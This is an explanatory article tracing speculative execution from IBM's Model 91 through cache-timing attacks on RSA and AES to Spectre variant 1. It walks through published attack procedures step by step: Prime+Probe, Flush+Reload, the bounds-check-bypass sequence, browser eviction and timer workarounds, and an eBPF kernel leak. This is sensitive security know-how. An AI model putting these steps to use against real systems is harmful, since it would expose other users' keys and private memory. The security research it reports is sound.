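# Speculative execution and the twenty-year path to Spectre and Meltdown

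## What does a processor do when it runs instructions ahead of time?

Spectre and Meltdown are two attacks on computer processors that let a program recover data it isn't allowed to read, including passwords. Researchers at Google, Graz University of Technology and several other institutions disclosed them in January 2018. Both rely on a technique common to fast processors since the mid-1990s, in which the processor runs some instructions before it can tell whether the program needs them, and discards the results if the program doesn't.

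### Architecture, caches and the kernel

Engineers describe a processor at two levels. Its *architecture* is the set of instructions it accepts, with an exact definition of what each one does. Its *microarchitecture* is the way a particular chip carries those instructions out. Different chips can share one architecture, which is why a new PC can run old programs. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces this arrangement back to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Under it, a machine is correct if it produces the results the architecture specifies, however long it takes.

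A program lists its instructions in order, and a programmer can reason as if the processor finished each one before starting the next. Smith and Sohi (1995), in *The Microarchitecture of Superscalar Processors*, point out that fast chips had by then stopped working that way and kept only the "outward appearance of sequential execution". This leaves designers a lot of freedom in how a chip runs the instructions.

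Processors run instructions ahead of time because memory is slow. Fogh (2017), in *Negative Result*, puts a read from main memory at around 200 clock cycles (ticks of the processor's clock). To avoid some of these slow reads, processors keep copies of recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. A read from the nearest cache takes around 5 cycles. Modern Intel processors typically have three levels of cache, each larger and slower than the one before. A chip usually has several cores, each able to run its own program. Each core has the first two levels of cache to itself and shares the third with the other cores.

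Caches hold memory in fixed chunks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. When a program reads memory, the processor checks the cache levels one at a time and goes to main memory only if none of them has the data, as Kocher, Horn and colleagues describe in *Spectre Attacks*. It then usually stores the line in the cache and evicts an older line to make room. The architecture doesn't specify this change to the cache, but a program can detect it by timing a later read.

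The processor also has to keep programs out of memory that does not belong to them. The most sensitive memory belongs to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Each program has its own page tables, a map that translates the program's addresses into physical memory addresses a page at a time and holds a few permission bits for every page. One of these bits determines whether ordinary programs can access the page. If a program tries to read a page without that permission, the processor raises an exception and jumps to a handler in the kernel instead of running the program's next instruction.

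An ordinary program's memory map includes the kernel's pages. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues explain in *Meltdown* that this makes it quick to switch between program and kernel, because the map can stay the same. The kernel also has to work on the memory of every program, so Linux and OS X mapped all of physical memory into the kernel's part of the map. With this layout, a permission bit kept programs from reading everything in the machine's memory. The processor checks that bit while it translates the address, and Smith and Sohi note that many designs begin to look in the nearest cache before the translation is complete.

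### IBM's Model 91 and Tomasulo's algorithm

Running instructions out of order goes back to the 1960s. IBM wanted the System/360 Model 91 to outperform its earlier 7090 by a factor of ten to a hundred. Faster circuits would supply only a factor of four, according to *The IBM System/360 Model 91* (Anderson, Sparacio and Tomasulo, 1967), and the rest had to come from better organisation. Memory was already the main difficulty, though the six-cycle wait IBM designed for was short by later standards.

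The Model 91 worked like an assembly line, with many instructions in progress at once. The line stalls when one instruction needs the result of another, and the hard part is telling real dependencies from accidental ones. The Model 91 had only four registers (the slots inside a processor that hold the numbers it is working on) for floating-point arithmetic, so programs constantly reused the same register for unrelated calculations. Suppose a program loads a number into register 0, divides it and stores the quotient, then loads a new number into register 0 and adds something to it. The addition doesn't depend on the division, but a simple machine makes it wait because both use register 0.

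Tomasulo, in *An Efficient Algorithm for Exploiting Multiple Arithmetic Units*, published in 1967, removed the accidental wait as follows.

1. Each instruction goes to a *reservation station*, a waiting place in front of the circuits that will execute it. The Model 91 had three for addition and two for multiplication and division.
2. If one of its inputs is not ready, the station takes a tag instead, a four-bit number that identifies the unit due to produce the missing value.
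3. A unit that finishes broadcasts its result and its tag to all the stations and registers over a shared connection, the common data bus. Any station or register with a matching tag copies the result.
4. A station's instruction can start as soon as both inputs have arrived, whatever its place in the program.

Each register also carries a tag identifying the latest instruction due to write to it. In the example, the second load replaces the tag on register 0. The addition therefore waits only for that load. When the quotient arrives, its tag no longer matches the one on register 0, so it cannot overwrite the newer number. The addition finishes before the division in Tomasulo's timing chart. The scheme cut each pass of a loop typical of scientific programs from 17 cycles to 11. The hardware looked about eight instructions ahead.

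Branches were a separate problem. At a branch, the program takes one of two routes depending on some result, which the processor often doesn't have yet. The Model 91 normally continued with the instructions directly after the branch, in what Anderson and his co-authors called conditional mode. It decoded these instructions, sent them to the execution units and began to fetch their data, but didn't let the units complete them until the result was known. Even this cautious version needed so many interlocks that they doubted it would be worth keeping as memory got faster, but memory instead became much slower relative to processors.

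When an instruction failed on the IBM System/360 Model 91, later instructions might already have changed the registers. The hardware to restore the earlier state looked so complex and costly that the designers relaxed the System/360 specification instead, allowing "imprecise" interrupts that could leave a program stopped in a state that no step-by-step execution would have produced. Apart from two models derived from the 91, IBM's later machines in the family went back to changing registers and memory in strict program order, according to Smith and Pleszkun's 1985 paper *Implementation of Precise Interrupts in Pipelined Processors*, which compares five ways to get exact recovery without losing the speed.

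Smith and Pleszkun call an interrupt precise if every instruction before the place marked by the program counter has taken full effect on the registers and main memory, and no instruction after it has had any effect on them. In simulations based on a Cray supercomputer, the simplest of five methods, which makes instructions finish in order, reduced performance by about 16% at best. Three of the other four reduced it by as little as 3%. By 1995 one of the five, the *reorder buffer*, was the most popular in fast processors. It is a queue that holds instructions in program order. Instructions can execute in any order, but each result waits in the queue until its instruction reaches the front, and only then goes to the registers.

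### The Pentium Pro and its contemporaries

On 16 February 1995, Intel (1995) presented the design of its next PC processor, the P6, later sold as the Pentium Pro. Intel called the design "Dynamic Execution". It combined branch prediction, running instructions as soon as their data is ready, and speculative execution, which means running instructions past a branch based on a guess about which way the branch will go. The idea for Dynamic Execution dated from 1990, when the previous chip, the Pentium, was still a software simulation.

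*Intel's P6 Uses Decoupled Superscalar Design*, Gwennap's article in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* the same day, called the combination "neither new nor unique" but highly effective. A Pentium stopped entirely when an instruction had to wait for memory, whereas the P6 ran later instructions in the meantime and then returned to the waiting one. Intel estimated that this and the related changes gave about 40% more work per clock cycle on integer programs.

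Other makers were doing the same thing at the same time, and one did it first. The following figures come from Gwennap's comparison, and some are estimates for chips that were not yet on sale.

| Processor | Maker | Instructions handled out of order | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium (100 MHz) | Intel | none | 2nd quarter 1994 |
| Nx586 | NexGen | 14 | 3rd quarter 1994 |
| K5 | AMD | 16 | 3rd quarter 1995 |
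| M1 | Cyrix | limited | 3rd quarter 1995 |
| P6 | Intel | 40 | 3rd quarter 1995 |
| R10000 | MIPS | 32 | 4th quarter 1995 |

Digital's Alpha 21164 instead issued instructions in program order and relied on a fast clock. It also predicted branches, but could have only one undecided prediction at a time. Intel formally announced the Pentium Pro in November 1995. Slater (1995), in *Intel Boosts Pentium Pro to 200 MHz*, judged it the clear leader on integer programs, the first x86 chip to hold that position.

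### One instruction on the P6

When the P6 decodes an instruction that adds a number in memory to a register, it produces two simpler steps, or micro-operations, a load that fetches the number and an addition. Each takes the next free place in the reorder buffer, which has 40. A table records that the register's newest value will come from the addition's place, so later instructions that read the register look there. This is Tomasulo's tagging again, with places in the buffer as tags.

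Both micro-operations then enter the reservation station, which on the P6 is a single pool with room for 20. The load has its inputs, so it goes to the data cache, which returns the number in three cycles if the number is there. The addition waits for the number. If the number is in neither of the P6's two caches, the wait is long, and the processor meanwhile runs any later micro-operations that don't depend on the load or the addition.

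When the number arrives, the addition executes and writes its sum into its place in the reorder buffer. The processor copies the sum into the register only at *retirement*, after every earlier micro-operation has completed successfully. The P6 can retire up to three micro-operations per cycle, always in program order. An instruction takes at least 12 cycles to get through the processor, and 18 on average.

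Now suppose the load targets a page the program is not allowed to read. Intel's processors, as Fogh describes them, flag the load's entry in the reorder buffer but raise the exception only when the load comes up for retirement. They wait because the load might lie beyond a wrongly guessed branch, in which case it isn't part of the program's actual path and must not cause an exception. A load that reaches retirement is certain to be on that path, so the processor raises the exception, discards everything behind the load and enters the kernel. Other instructions can run between the flagging and the exception, and Meltdown depends on that interval.

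### Guessing at branches

To guess which way a branch will go, the processor keeps a basic table of small counters and uses the branch's address to choose one. The counter goes up when the program takes the branch and down when it does not, and the processor predicts whichever outcome has been more common lately. For the branch at the end of a loop that runs a hundred times, this gives about one wrong guess per hundred.

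The P6 used a finer method. It stored the last four outcomes for each of up to 512 branches, so it could detect a repeating pattern such as taken, taken, not taken. It also stored the address each branch had jumped to, so it could start fetching from there at once. Gwennap expected it to predict correctly close to 90% of the time on a standard set of integer programs. A wrong guess delayed the processor by at least 11 cycles, and typically about 15.

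After a wrong guess, the processor discards every instruction after the branch from the reorder buffer, restores its record of where each register's value is stored, and resumes on the correct path. The MIPS R10000 sped this up by saving a copy of that record at each predicted branch, with room for four copies. Kocher and colleagues call instructions that execute but never retire *transient* instructions.

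### What a 200-cycle wait costs

According to Hill and colleagues, Intel's more recent Skylake chip can issue four instructions per cycle and have up to 224 in progress. Suppose a program reaches a branch whose outcome depends on a value in main memory that takes 200 cycles to fetch.

If the processor stops at the branch for the full 200 cycles, it loses up to 200 × 4 = 800 chances to issue an instruction, though real programs seldom sustain four per cycle. If it guesses which way the branch will go, it can keep issuing instructions for 56 cycles, until its 224 places are full. It then has to stop too, because nothing past the branch can retire until the branch is resolved. A correct guess therefore saves about 56 of the 200 cycles.

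The gain is much larger when the instructions past the branch include slow reads. Smith and Sohi's worked example is a sorting loop with 13 instructions per pass, two of them branches. Suppose that in a loop of that size, one branch on each pass tests a new value from main memory. About 17 passes fit into Skylake's 224 places. A processor that waits for the value at each of those branches spends 17 × 200 = 3,400 cycles waiting. One that guesses correctly starts all 17 reads within the first 56 cycles and has the last value by about cycle 256, provided that memory can serve that many reads at once.

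A wrong guess loses little time, typically 15 cycles on the P6. Counting all 15 as a loss overstates the penalty, since a processor that had stopped at the branch would also need time to restart. Even so, if *p* is the probability of guessing right, the average gain in the simple case is 56*p* − 15(1 − *p*) cycles, which is positive whenever *p* is above 15/71, or about 21%. A coin toss would therefore save time on average, and at 90% accuracy the gain is about 49 cycles per branch.

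Accuracy also matters because the processor makes many guesses in a row. Those 17 passes contain 34 branches. If errors were independent, a predictor that is right 90% of the time would get all 34 right in about 3% of cases, and one that is right 99% of the time would do so in about 71%. The processor can correct some errors early, when the branch does not depend on a slow read. Even so, a processor that runs this far ahead routinely executes instructions and then discards them.

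Processors would be much slower without speculation. McLellan (2018), in *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 1*, reports on a panel of processor designers and says a processor without speculation or caches would have under 5% of current performance. Because that figure covers the loss of both, it does not show how much speculation contributes alone. Hill and colleagues, who include members of that panel, conjecture that it would be hard to build a viable fast processor without speculation.

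### What the processor undoes, and what it leaves

When the processor discards transient instructions, it undoes all their effects on the state that the architecture defines. The registers end up as if the instructions had never run. Their stores never reach memory, because the processor holds each store in a buffer until it retires, and discarded instructions never retire. The processor also drops any exception flagged on a discarded instruction.

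If a transient instruction reads from memory, the processor puts the line into the cache, and the line stays there after the processor discards the instruction. Any line evicted to make room stays out. Lipp and colleagues demonstrated this with a short program in which an instruction that always raises an exception is followed by a read from an array. The read never retired and the program could never see the value, but the line it had touched was in the cache afterwards.

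The branch predictor does not go back to its earlier contents either. Once the processor knows the true outcome of a branch, it updates the predictor's counters with that outcome, and those updates affect later guesses.

A cache line left behind by discarded instructions is not a fault under the definition of correctness that dates from 1964. The line is an accurate copy of memory, so later reads of that address return the right value whether or not the line is there, and removing it would take extra work without changing any result. Leaving it in place also satisfies Smith and Pleszkun's definition of an exact recovery, which covers the program counter, the registers and main memory. The only difference is that the next read of that address takes about 5 cycles instead of about 200.

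## How can the timing of memory reveal what another program is doing?

A program can easily measure a difference that large. On x86 processors, the RDTSC instruction returns the number of clock cycles since the last reset, and ordinary programs can normally run it. Other programs on the chip use the same cache, so how long a program's own reads take depends partly on what the others have been doing.

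### Covert channels and timing attacks

Researchers knew that programs could leak information indirectly long before anyone attacked a cache. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data on. Even if the customer blocks its files and messages, the program can vary the load it puts on the machine, and an accomplice can watch the machine slow down and speed up. Lampson called routes of this kind covert channels. A side channel uses the same sort of effect, but the information comes from a victim that isn't trying to send anything, rather than from a deliberate sender.

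Paul Kocher, later first author on the Spectre paper, showed in 1996 that timing could break cryptography. In RSA, a system for encryption and digital signatures, a key's owner signs a message by raising a number to a secret power. The simplest method takes each bit of the secret exponent in turn, squaring the running result and, if the bit is 1, also multiplying by the original number. For the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary, the steps are square, multiply, square, multiply, square, square, multiply. Anyone who sees that sequence can read off the exponent.

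Kocher's attacker knows many messages but can measure only the total time each one takes to process. The attacker guesses one bit of the secret key, calculates how long the steps so far would take for each message, and subtracts that from the total. If the guess is right, the remaining times vary less across messages. Kocher listed cache hits among the reasons that timings vary, but his attack didn't rely on them.

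A few cryptographers then looked at caches specifically. Bernstein (2004), in *Cache-timing attacks on AES*, credits Kelsey, Schneier, Wagner and Hall with suggesting that cache hits could be used to attack ciphers with large lookup tables. He credits both Page and Tsunoo's group with timing attacks on the older cipher DES. The US standards body NIST, however, judged table lookups "not vulnerable to timing attacks" in October 2000, when it chose the cipher that became AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard.

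### Bernstein's timing curves

AES encrypts 16 bytes of data with a key, usually also 16 bytes long, in ten rounds. Fast software did most of the computation by looking up values in precomputed tables of 256 entries. In the first round, each lookup position is a plaintext byte XORed with a key byte. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so XORing with the same number twice restores the original.

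Some table positions are persistently slower to read than others because the encryption code also reads its input, key and temporary variables, which on a given machine can push particular parts of the tables out of the nearest cache. On the Athlon processor that Bernstein used, a read took 3 cycles from the nearest cache and 11 from the next one.

To exploit this, an attacker first runs the same software on an identical machine with a known key. For one plaintext byte, the attacker plots the average encryption time for each of the byte's 256 possible values, then makes the same plot with timings from the victim. Both plots have the same heights because the same table positions are slow or fast on both machines, but the heights appear in a different order because the plaintext byte is XORed with a different key byte on each machine.

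Suppose that with key byte 0x00 (the 0x marks a hexadecimal number) encryption is slow when the plaintext byte is 0x1A. The position looked up is 0x1A XOR 0x00 = 0x1A, so that position is slow. With the unknown key, encryption is slow when the plaintext byte is 0x7C. The slow position hasn't moved, so 0x7C XOR *k* = 0x1A, and therefore

*k* = 0x7C XOR 0x1A = 0x66.

In binary, 01111100 XOR 00011010 = 01100110. Real timings are noisy and neighbouring table entries share a cache line, so a single peak is weak evidence. A better method is to try all 256 values of *k* and see which ones line up the two curves.

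In a cruder version from November 2004, Bernstein timed AES on his own machine under ten random keys and noted which value of each plaintext byte made it slowest. For three of the 16 bytes, the slowest value XORed with the key byte was 135 nearly every time, which revealed 24 bits of the key within minutes. He had done nothing to disturb the cache. By April 2005 he had a complete attack against a server he wrote himself. In a June message to a cryptography mailing list, *AES cache timing attack*, Bernstein (2005) explained that timings had given him 105 of the 128 key bits, and that he had searched the remaining 2²³ keys (about 8 million) by trying each on a known message.

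### Percival's spy thread

Bernstein timed the victim's work, but Colin Percival, a doctoral student, used a spy program that timed only its own reads. He targeted Intel's Pentium 4 with Hyper-Threading, which runs two threads (streams of instructions, possibly from different programs) on one core at the same time. The threads share the core's caches.

A cache groups its lines into sets, and a line's address determines the one set it can occupy. The Pentium 4's nearest data cache had 32 sets, each with room for four lines of 64 bytes. Percival, in *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit*, first used this to build a covert channel between two programs that share no memory:

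1. The spy reads an array of its own that exactly fills the cache.
2. The sender transmits 32 bits at a time, one per set. To send a 1 it reads an address belonging to that set, which pushes out some of the spy's data. To send a 0 it leaves the set alone.
3. The spy reads its array again and times each set. A slow set means 1. These reads also refill the cache for the next round.

One round took about 5,000 cycles, which gives a raw rate of roughly 2.2 megabytes a second on a 2.8 GHz chip. Up to a quarter of the bits arrived wrong, and at that error rate even an ideal error-correcting code can deliver only about 19% of the raw rate, which is the 400 kilobytes a second that Percival reports. The larger second-level cache gave about 100 kilobytes a second.

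The same spy program also works on a victim that isn't cooperating. Percival ran it beside OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while OpenSSL signed with a 1,024-bit RSA key. OpenSSL splits this job into two calculations, each with a 512-bit exponent. Its squaring and multiplying routines use different working memory, so they disturb different cache sets, and the spy could tell them apart. Because OpenSSL handled several exponent bits per multiplication, the sequence of operations revealed only about 200 bits of each exponent. The multiplications also loaded one of 16 precomputed numbers from memory, and the cache set it came from often narrowed the choice to two, which revealed about 110 more bits. With about 310 of the 512 bits known for each exponent, recovering the whole key is easy.

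Percival asked chip designers to change how caches evict data, so that a thread could evict another thread's line only if the other thread held more than its fair share of the set. He recommended that chips with several cores either apply a similar rule or not share caches between cores. He said he lacked the expertise to judge whether this was practical for the cache nearest the core, where every cycle matters.

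### Prime+Probe and the encrypted disk

Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer were working on AES at the same time. They published *Cache attacks and countermeasures* (Osvik, Shamir and Tromer, 2005), followed by a full-length paper, *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009). They started from the fact that memory protection guards the data in a cache but doesn't fully guard the record of which addresses a program has used. They measured that record in two ways.

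In *Evict+Time*, the attacker triggers an encryption, which brings the tables into the cache, and then reads enough of its own memory to push one line of a table out of the cache. The attacker triggers the same encryption again and times it. If the encryption needs the missing line, it tends to run slower. The drawback is that the measured time also includes everything else the encryption service does.

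*Prime+Probe* is closer to Percival's spy. The attacker fills the cache with its own data, triggers one encryption, and then times how long it takes to read that data back, set by set. The slow sets are the ones the encryption used. Because the attacker times a simple operation of its own, delays in the victim's code matter much less. Each encryption also yields a measurement for every line of the tables instead of a single measurement.

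A 64-byte cache line holds 16 four-byte table entries, so seeing which line a lookup touched reveals the top four bits of the entry's position in the table. The attacker knows the plaintext byte, so this gives the top four bits of the key byte. But each encryption makes 36 lookups in each main table, and the attacker can't tell them apart. For a wrong guess at the key byte, the chance that none of the other 35 lookups touches the predicted line is (1 − 16/256)³⁵, or about 10%. So roughly one useful measurement in ten rules out a wrong guess, and a few dozen are enough if there is no noise.

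That yields half the key, and the remaining 64 bits are too many to search. In the second round, the lookup positions depend on several key bytes, but four lookups each depend on the unknown low bits of only four bytes. For each of these, an attacker can try all 2¹⁶ combinations of those bits and check them against the same kind of data.

| Target | Processor | Method | Encryptions or writes needed |
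|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL library call | Athlon 64 | Evict+Time | about 500,000 |
| OpenSSL library call | Athlon 64 | Prime+Probe | 300 |
| OpenSSL library call | Pentium 4E | Prime+Probe | 16,000 |
| Linux encrypted disk | Athlon 64 | Prime+Probe | 800 |

The last row shows the most striking attack, on Linux's dm-crypt, which encrypts a whole disk partition with one key. Any user who can write a file there can make dm-crypt encrypt data they chose. Tromer and colleagues recovered the full key after 800 writes, with 65 milliseconds of measurement and 3 seconds of analysis. They ran Bernstein's code against the same disk for ten hours and got no signal. Their own test somewhat favoured the attack, since they knew how the victim's memory addresses mapped to physical memory and used an encryption mode that suits it better than the recommended one. Without the knowledge of addresses, their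 OpenSSL attack needed 8,000 encryptions instead of 300, which is still very few.

Tromer and colleagues also attacked a victim without triggering its encryptions or seeing its data. On a Pentium 4E with Hyper-Threading, a spy program watched the cache for one minute while another program encrypted English text. Most lowercase letters share the same top four bits, so the most heavily used table lines revealed about 45.7 bits of information about the key. The researchers warned that virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) would offer little protection.

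### Flush+Reload

Prime+Probe identifies only a cache set, and many unrelated addresses belong to the same set. Most attacks of this kind also needed the spy and the victim to run on the same core. *FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) removed both limits when the spy and victim share some memory. It built on a technique by Gullasch and colleagues that still needed a single core.

Sharing memory is normal. If two programs use the same library, the operating system keeps one copy in physical memory and maps it into both. Neither can change it for the other. Some systems that host virtual machines go further: they search for identical pages and merge them, even if they belong to different customers. A round of Flush+Reload then has three steps:

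1. *Flush.* The spy removes one shared line from the cache with clflush, an x86 instruction that any program may use on memory it can read.
2. *Wait.* The spy gives the victim time to run.
3. *Reload.* The spy reads the line and times the read. A fast read means that someone has used the line since the flush.

On a Core i5 desktop, reads from the nearest cache took 44 cycles, including timing overhead, and over 98% of reads from main memory took 270 to 290. No read from memory took less than 200. A line loaded by the victim would come from the third-level cache, which adds 22 to 39 cycles, so Yarom and Falkner set the threshold between fast and slow reads at 120.

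The method is precise because the spy tests one particular 64-byte line, so other data in the same cache set doesn't produce a false signal. It worked across cores on Intel chips because their shared third-level cache held a copy of everything in the smaller caches. Flushing a line therefore removed it from every cache on the chip, and when the victim next read the line, on any core, it came back into the third level, where the spy could find it. AMD's recent chips at the time seemed not to be vulnerable, probably because their caches didn't keep such copies.

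Yarom and Falkner tested the method on GnuPG, an encryption program that used the square-and-multiply procedure. They monitored three cache lines of its code, one each in the routines for squaring, multiplying and reducing the result, and checked them every 2,500 cycles. A square followed by a multiply meant that a bit of the secret exponent was 1, and a square alone meant that it was 0. From a single signature or decryption, the spy program recovered an average of 98.7% of the exponent's bits when both programs ran under the same operating system, and 96.7% when it ran in a separate virtual machine. The errors fell in different places each time, so two observations were enough to recover the key. The machines were otherwise idle, and more load would have added noise.

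### How chip makers and cryptographers responded

Percival announced his attack on 13 May 2005 at a conference in Ottawa. CRN's *Security Threat Seen In Intel's Hyper-Threading Technology* (2005) quoted his advice that administrators of multi-user systems should disable Hyper-Threading immediately. The Register (2005) reported Intel's view that the flaw was "not considered critical" and that updates to Microsoft's operating systems and Linux would fix it. Intel also said that other processors with simultaneous threads had the same weakness, which CERT/CC, a clearing house for vulnerability reports, thought likely. FreeBSD, whose security team Percival had worked with before the announcement, issued an advisory.

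Intel responded by leaving the repair to software, and Percival's advice on eviction seems to have had little effect on its chips. The processor that Yarom and Falkner attacked eight years later shared its largest cache among four cores.

Linux developers argued over which software should change. Patocka (2005), in *Re: Hyper-Threading Vulnerability*, quotes Andi Kleen, who wanted to fix the cryptographic code rather than "break a useful performance enhancement for everybody else". Andy Isaacson replied that cryptographers would lose a fivefold gain in speed, though he admitted this was a wild guess. Percival estimated that the loss for RSA could be as little as 10%. For AES, the loss could be larger than Isaacson guessed. According to Tromer and colleagues, replacing the tables with plain logic made AES more than ten times slower, unless the software could encrypt many blocks in parallel.

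Cryptographers were also divided. Finney (2005), in *AES cache timing attack*, found Bernstein's result "pretty alarming", although the server was somewhat artificial and reported its own timings. Gutmann (2005), replying under the same title, objected that no real protocol would encrypt whatever an attacker sent it, and suggested shortening the paper's advice to "Don't do that, then." When the disk attack came up that November, Koch (2005), a GnuPG developer who wasn't sure he had read the paper, answered in *AES sidechannel attack by Osvik/Shamir/Tromer* that using private keys on a multi-user machine was a bad idea anyway.

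Gutmann had a point about Bernstein's server, but the disk attack needed only permission to write a file. Koch's advice became harder to put into practice once companies began renting out virtual machines on shared hardware.

Some repairs followed. At Intel's suggestion, OpenSSL version 0.9.7h changed its RSA code to read every cache line of its table of precomputed numbers at each lookup, so an observer who can see only which lines were read learns nothing. Tromer and colleagues noted that this didn't fully hide the lookup on the Athlon 64, where the timing of a read can also depend on its position within a line. By 2009 Intel, AMD, Sun and Via had announced or built chips with AES circuits, which don't use the tables. GnuPG changed its RSA code in 2013, after Yarom and Falkner reported their attack.

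### Constant-time code and its assumption

The lasting response was a rule for writing cryptographic software. Percival's version is that the path through the code and the sequence of memory accesses should be "oblivious to the data and key being used". Programmers call this *constant-time* code. In practice it means:

- no branch whose direction depends on a secret
- no memory address that depends on a secret
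- no instruction whose own duration depends on a secret it works on

For example, constant-time code chooses between two values according to a secret bit by computing both and combining them with logical operations, so the same instructions run whatever the bit is. Bernstein went further and argued for ciphers that need no tables. His 2004 paper included one, Salsa10, which used only additions, logical operations and fixed shifts and rotations, and ran faster than AES on his Athlon.

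The rule was a big change. Percival counted over a thousand "if" statements in OpenSSL's large-number arithmetic alone, though not all of them would have depended on secrets. Yarom and Falkner considered the rule too burdensome for software outside cryptography, even though their attack worked there too.

Percival stated in a footnote the assumption that the hardware has no instructions whose timing depends on their data, but left another assumption unstated: that only the instructions a program officially executes matter. A programmer checks a program against the rule by asking whether any branch or address in those instructions depends on a secret, so the check misses transient instructions. Suppose a program encrypts a message in a loop of ten rounds, then uses a byte of the finished ciphertext to choose a table entry. This obeys the rule because the ciphertext is public. But if the processor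 wrongly guesses that the loop has ended after one round, it may read the table at a position that depends on a partly encrypted byte, which can reveal part of the key. The processor discards the result, but the line it loaded stays in the cache.

Yarom and Falkner's spy program detected speculation. While GnuPG was still working out whether a bit was 1, the processor sometimes began fetching the squaring code it would need if the bit were 0. They treated this as noise and moved their probes towards the end of each routine, which removed the effect on one of their two machines. GnuPG's repaired code still had one short branch that depended on the secret bit. Yarom and Falkner thought speculation would help to hide it, because the processor would probably fetch the code in that branch whatever the bit was.

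## How does Spectre make a program leak its own memory?

Speculation, which Yarom and Falkner treated as noise, can also leak secrets. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes the processor to guess wrongly while it is running another program, the victim. Before the processor discovers the mistake, the victim's own instructions read a secret and use it to choose a memory address to load. The processor discards those instructions, but the cache line they loaded remains, and the attacker finds it by timing reads.

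Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, and Kocher and colleagues described two ways to make the processor guess wrong. *Bounds check bypass*, or variant 1, uses a branch that tests whether an input is valid. *Branch target injection*, or variant 2, uses a branch whose destination the program looks up as it runs.

### Bounds check bypass

Kocher and colleagues explain variant 1 with two lines of code that could belong to the kernel or to a library:

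```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The number *x* comes from outside the program, possibly from an attacker. The first line is a bounds check, which makes sure that *x* is a valid position in array1, a list of bytes. The second line takes the byte at that position, multiplies it by 256 and reads array2 at the resulting position.

The check matters because array1[x] means the byte *x* places after the start of array1. If array1 starts at address 4,000,000 and a secret is at address 5,000,000, then array1[1,000,000] is the secret. The check stops the program from reading outside array1 as long as the processor runs its instructions in order.

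Suppose the secret byte is the letter T, which computers store as the number 84. The attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of *x*, so that the branch predictor's record for this branch favours "in range".
2. The attacker evicts array1_size and array2 from the cache. The secret itself has to be in the cache, for example because the victim has just used it.
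3. The attacker calls the code with the out-of-range *x* that leads to the secret. The processor has to fetch array1_size from main memory before it can decide the branch. In the meantime it predicts that *x* is in range and carries on.
4. The processor transiently reads the secret byte, 84, computes 84 × 256 = 21,504, and requests position 21,504 of array2 from memory.
5. The value of array1_size arrives and the check fails. The processor discards both reads, but the line containing position 21,504 still ends up in the cache.
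6. The attacker times a read of array2 at each of the positions 0, 256, 512 and so on up to 65,280, one for each possible byte. Only position 21,504 is fast, and 21,504 / 256 = 84, the letter T.

Finally, the attacker uses Flush+Reload to recover the byte that the victim's discarded instructions encoded in the cache. The attacker then adds one to *x* and repeats the procedure for the next byte.

The transient instructions have only as long as it takes to fetch array1_size from main memory. Reading the secret is quick because it is in the cache. The read from array2 is slow because the attacker evicted that array, but it only needs to start before the check fails.

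Multiplying by 256 spreads the candidates out. Without it, 84 and 85 would select neighbouring bytes in the same 64-byte line, and the attacker would learn only the top two bits of the secret. In the published version of the paper, Kocher and colleagues multiply by 4,096 instead, which puts T at position 344,064. The wider spacing avoids interference from prefetching, in which the processor loads nearby lines because the program may need them soon.

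Step 6 requires an array2 that the attacker can read. Otherwise, the attacker can use Prime+Probe to find which line the victim loaded, or call the same code again with a valid *x* and time the whole call. The call tends to be faster if the byte at that valid position is also 84, because the line it needs is already in the cache.

Other code can leak in the same way. The branch might test an object's type or the result of an earlier safety check, and many instructions may separate the branch from the reads.

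### From a test program to the Linux kernel

Kocher and colleagues tested variant 1 mostly on a Surface Pro 3 tablet with an Intel Haswell processor. Their test program made five valid calls for every out-of-range one, and repeated the measurement until one candidate byte value was clearly ahead of the others. The unoptimised program read about 10 kilobytes a second, with errors in under 0.01% of cases. At that speed, reading a 256-byte secret takes about a fortieth of a second, but reading a gigabyte takes more than a day, so an attacker benefits from knowing where to look. The victim code and the attack code were in the same program, so the experiment demonstrated the leak without crossing any security boundary.

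The attack still worked with 188 simple instructions inserted between the bounds check and the two reads. The reorder buffer on the chip tested holds 192 micro-operations, so the processor had filled almost all of it with work it would later discard.

A second experiment broke out of a web browser's sandbox, which is supposed to confine each web page's JavaScript programs to their own data. Chrome translates JavaScript into machine code while the page runs, a technique called just-in-time (JIT) compilation, and the compiled code checks array positions before reading. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script that contained the vulnerable pattern, so they did not have to find it in anyone else's program. In Chrome 62, the script read private memory of the browser process running it.

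JavaScript can't issue the clflush instruction, so the script evicted data from the cache by reading about 2,000 other addresses spaced 4,096 bytes apart. Chrome had made its precise clock less accurate to hinder timing attacks, so the script kept time using a count that a second thread continually decreased in shared memory. Kocher and colleagues gave no speed for this attack. Other researchers have since extended it. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) mentions a version that worked in both Safari and Chrome, and a related attack that stole login tokens from web applications in Firefox.

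Horn attacked the Linux kernel. He had not found an exploitable instance of the pattern in existing software, so he supplied his own through eBPF, a kernel feature that runs small programs from ordinary users. The kernel checks each program for safety before running it and checks array positions while it runs. Horn's program passed those checks and never read out of bounds in official execution.

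Horn made the array's length slow to fetch by using a counter that the kernel stores in the same cache line, which tracks how many programs use the array. When another core changes the counter, the line moves to that core, and the next read of the length has to wait for it. His program leaked one bit at a time by loading one of two lines, instead of one byte at a time by loading one of 256.

On a Haswell-generation Intel Xeon, the attack read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes a second after roughly four seconds of preparation. It ran as an ordinary user on a standard Linux configuration and could reach any address within a 4 GiB range. On an AMD PRO processor, it worked only if the administrator had turned on eBPF's JIT compiler, which was off by default. The published Spectre paper, which Horn co-wrote, reports a rate of about 5,000 bytes a second on a Haswell chip.

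### Branch target injection

Variant 1 lets an attacker choose only between the branch's two existing routes. An *indirect* branch can go to many places because it takes its destination from a register or from memory. Programs use indirect branches when, for example, they call a function whose address is stored in a table. If the destination isn't in the cache, the processor predicts it and starts running the code at the predicted address.

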